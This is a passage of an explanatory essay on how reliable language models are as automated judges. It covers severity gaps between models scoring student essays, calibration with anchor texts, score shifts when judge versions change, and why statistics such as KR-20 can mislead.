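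The models also used the answer options on these three questions inconsistently. The thresholds between options should rise, so that "strongly agree" is harder to reach than "agree". When a higher option is easier to reach than the one below it, the lower option is never the most likely answer, and a difference of one point means little. Measuring agreement did not reveal this problem, because the models agreed well about violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient similar to kappa). Human raters have the problem too, since the human scale works better when the five options on each of these questions are merged into two.

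We can't apply these figures to summaries or stories, because hatefulness is a different property from quality and people wrote all the comments. The method would still work, since it needs only texts, questions and raters. An automated judge of summaries or stories can also rank them almost as people do but apply a different standard for an 8. But the hate speech scale began with a theory of how comments get worse, from disrespect to calls for genocide. An evaluator would need a similar theory of how a summary improves from a 7 to an 8, and there is no agreed theory of this kind for overall quality.

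### Twelve judges, 219 points apart

Automated judges may differ most in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the severity of 12 language models, pre-registering the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. All 12 scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven also scored 1,400 student essays in English.

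On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 models fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation hardly distinguishes the two models because shifting all of a model's scores by the same amount doesn't change it.

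Trained people differ much less in severity than the models do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages were about 1% of the scale apart, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. This exaggerates the difference, because a range across 11 models tends to be wider than a gap between two people. Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead and found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as the two people's averages would suggest.

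The zero point on the Brazilian scale is less certain than the spread between the models. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and there is no record of who marked which essay. Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 189 points lower than the websites did, but the websites may have been generous. The 219-point gap between the models doesn't depend on the websites' standards.

How severely a model judges depends partly on its prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the instructions, about 95% of pairs of judges kept the same order of severity in Portuguese, but only about 78% did in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five also made some judges much harsher and others more lenient. An evaluator therefore has to calibrate the model together with its prompt, its rubric and the kind of text it will score.

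### Rankings and pass marks

How much a judge's severity matters depends on how the scores are used. Suppose three essays deserve 700, 650 and 610, and a judge takes 150 points off each, giving them 550, 500 and 460. The order and the gaps between the scores are still right, so a teacher can still pick the best essay. But if the pass mark is 600, all three essays fail when they should have passed.

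Nova Lite, an inexpensive Amazon model, scored the Brazilian essays 148 points too low. With a pass mark of 600, it failed 56% of all the essays even though the human scores would have passed them. It passed only 1% of the essays when the human scores would have failed them.

A ranking can also go wrong if different judges score different texts. Suppose a developer compares two writing models, and the second model's essays are 100 points better on average. If the judge scoring the second model's essays is 133 points harsher than the judge scoring the first model's, the second model's essays will look 33 points worse. A judge that is harsh only on informal prose will rank informal essays too low, even if it scores every essay.

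Sunkavalli also ranked the judges themselves by their agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa. Correcting for each judge's severity reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal changed weighted kappa by only 0.029. With so many pairs, chance could produce differences of up to 0.107. The study therefore found no evidence that severity leads evaluators to choose the wrong judge, though it couldn't have detected small effects.

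### What anchor essays repair

Evaluators usually correct a judge's severity with anchors, which are texts that people have already scored. The judge scores them too, and the evaluator adds the average difference (human score minus judge score) to the judge's other scores. Anchors calibrate the judge as fixed points calibrate a thermometer, except that the anchors' values come from raters.

Ten anchor essays reduced the judges' typical error on other Brazilian essays from 191 points to 167, and 100 anchors reduced it to 160. Most of the benefit came from the first ten because a few essays are enough to estimate an average difference. A correction that also rescaled the scores did slightly better, at 154 points. A more flexible correction, which matched the whole distribution of scores, did worse, at 178, probably because 100 essays are too few to estimate that distribution.

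For Nova Lite, 100 anchors cut the share of essays it wrongly failed from 56% to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of them. Adding the same number to every score can't correct disagreements between the judge and the human raters about which essays are better. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

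A single correction also fails if a judge is harsher on good essays than on weak ones. The Brazilian scores appeared to show this strongly, partly because an essay with a very high human score has often been lucky with its rater, so any second score tends to be lower. Sunkavalli could allow for this luck in the English essays because each had two human ratings. After that adjustment, judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays, but stretched it on one.

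### When a new version replaces the judge

Mercury doesn't change its rate of expansion overnight, but the company that provides a judge can replace the model behind it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in every pair:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
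| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school switched its automated judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students' scores would drop by 133 points even if they wrote equally well. Rescoring 100 anchor essays with each version removes this false decline on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Detecting a shift can take fewer essays. With 20 anchor essays, a statistical test detected each of four such shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100.

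Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change only severity, which would make the shift hard to notice. Someone who tracks agreement may therefore notice a change, but won't learn how many points to add or subtract. The study also lost access to one judge, Sonnet 4, when its provider restricted it before it could score the English essays.

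*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change that a new version of a judge can introduce. It can shift the origin of the scale, as when a thermometer's zero is wrong. More seriously, it can change the order of the texts, or lose resolution and give nearly all of them the same score.

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mostly through a uniform upward shift in scores. Mistral Small 3.2 distinguished less between proposals than version 3.1 did, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Switching from 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30%. The new version still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt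 restored some of the variation in its scores.

The remedy depends on the kind of change. If the origin has moved, adding a constant can correct the scores. If the order has changed, the evaluator has to score the old texts again with the new judge. If the judge has lost resolution, no formula can recover differences that its scores don't contain, so the evaluator should keep the old judge or find a prompt that works. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 scores on anchor texts are enough to tell which change has occurred.

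The anchors must resemble the texts the judge will score. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on anchors that included deliberately chosen sound and flawed proposals. On the wider collection, the difference was only 0.11, which could have been due to chance. Newer judges also aren't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no dependable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models.

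### What repetition leaves unchanged

Evaluators often run a judge several times and average the scores to reduce chance variation, but Sunkavalli's judges had little of it. Nine of the 12 reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single score per essay, and the other three reached it with two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so an evaluator could reduce it by lowering the temperature instead of repeating runs.

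Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove all of a judge's error. Sonnet 4.6's typical error after three runs was 243 points. Its average severity of 189 points accounts for about 60% of the squared error (189² ÷ 243²), and more runs would not reduce that part. Correcting the severity perfectly would still leave an error of about 153 points (√(243² − 189²)), which includes the judge's deviations specific to individual essays and any mistakes in the human scores.

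Sunkavalli had also predicted that the best judges would be as accurate as a second trained person. On the English essays, the best judge was that accurate on one set of four. On the other three, people agreed with one another more closely than the judge agreed with them, so the prediction failed.

It is unclear whether the judges show a stronger halo effect than trained people. In the planned comparison, the judges' five scores for an essay seemed to influence one another more than trained people's scores do, but the people had marked different essays with a different rubric. When Sunkavalli compared judges and people on the same essays and rubric, the difference disappeared. In a later test on six of the cheaper models, asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect.

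### A reliability figure that describes the responses

Standard reliability statistics can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines one called KR-20, which suits checklists of yes-or-no criteria. For *K* criteria, it is

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ V)

where pᵢ is the share of responses that meet criterion *i*, and V is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others too.

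Suppose there are ten criteria, each met by half the responses, and meeting one is unrelated to meeting another. The sum of the criterion variances is 2.5, and so is V, the variance of the total scores, which makes KR-20 zero even if the judge never errs. Now suppose some responses are thorough and others thin, so that V rises to 5 while each criterion is still met half the time. The same judge gets a KR-20 of 0.56, though only the responses have changed.

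Zhu demonstrated this with short answers to science questions, built from known statements so that the correct verdict on every criterion was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each answer against ten criteria and gave usable verdicts for 180 answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The 0.52 therefore can't be read as the judge's reliability, because error-free labels scored about the same.

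The match was partly luck, because the judge's errors happened to cluster in certain questions and answers, which raised KR-20. If they had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. In Zhu's simulations, which are more general evidence, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the responses differed in completeness, even though the judge's error rate was fixed at 4.72%.

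A second statistic, the dependability index for a pass mark, is not the probability of a correct decision, although it looks like one. For the error-free labels, it was only 0.54 to 0.68, depending on the pass mark, even though every decision based on those labels was correct.

Error rates describe the judge much better. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. If it made errors at the same rates on discharge letters, it would overlook about one in ten missing doses but almost never wrongly report a dose as missing. A hospital could then, for example, have a person check every letter the judge passes. An evaluator needs correct labels for at least some of the texts to measure these rates.

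### What to report with a score

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use automated judges. The questions cover what the judge is meant to evaluate, what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, which model version and prompt the evaluator used, and how the final score is computed. On any view of quality, a report also needs the date, the judge's severity on a named set of anchors, and its error on texts like the ones it scored. The four views differ on what that error should be measured against.

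| View | What the report must name | What the error is |
|---|---|---|
| Text has a quality of its own | The property, the purpose of the text, and evidence that changing the property changes the score | Distance from the text's real quality, estimated from planted faults or outcomes |
| A specified group sets the score | The group, how the evaluator sampled it, and the conditions of rating | Distance from the average the whole group would give |
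| There are only particular raters' judgments | The readers whose judgments the score predicts, and how widely they differ | Distance from each reader's considered score |
| Only precise questions have objective answers | The criteria, the answer to each, the source for checking it, and who chose the weights | Rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting each criterion |

A realist could report the judge's 7 for the drug-trial summary as a measure of how well it informs a nurse, and add that the score falls to 3 when someone swaps the drug and placebo results. Someone interested in cardiologists' judgments could report that cardiologists would give the summary 6.5 on average, give or take 1. They would get this estimate by calibrating the judge on summaries that a sample of cardiologists had scored.

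A sceptic would want a separate prediction for each reader, such as 8 for one and 4 for another, and a measure of how much each reader's scores vary when they rate the same text again. Someone who thinks only precise questions have objective answers would want the report to list what the summary states and omits. The report could leave out the total score, or give it with the weights and show whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

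An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between these views can publish the individual ratings and the answers for each criterion along with any total. Readers can use those data to calculate an average or apply new weights, but they can't recover the data from a total alone.
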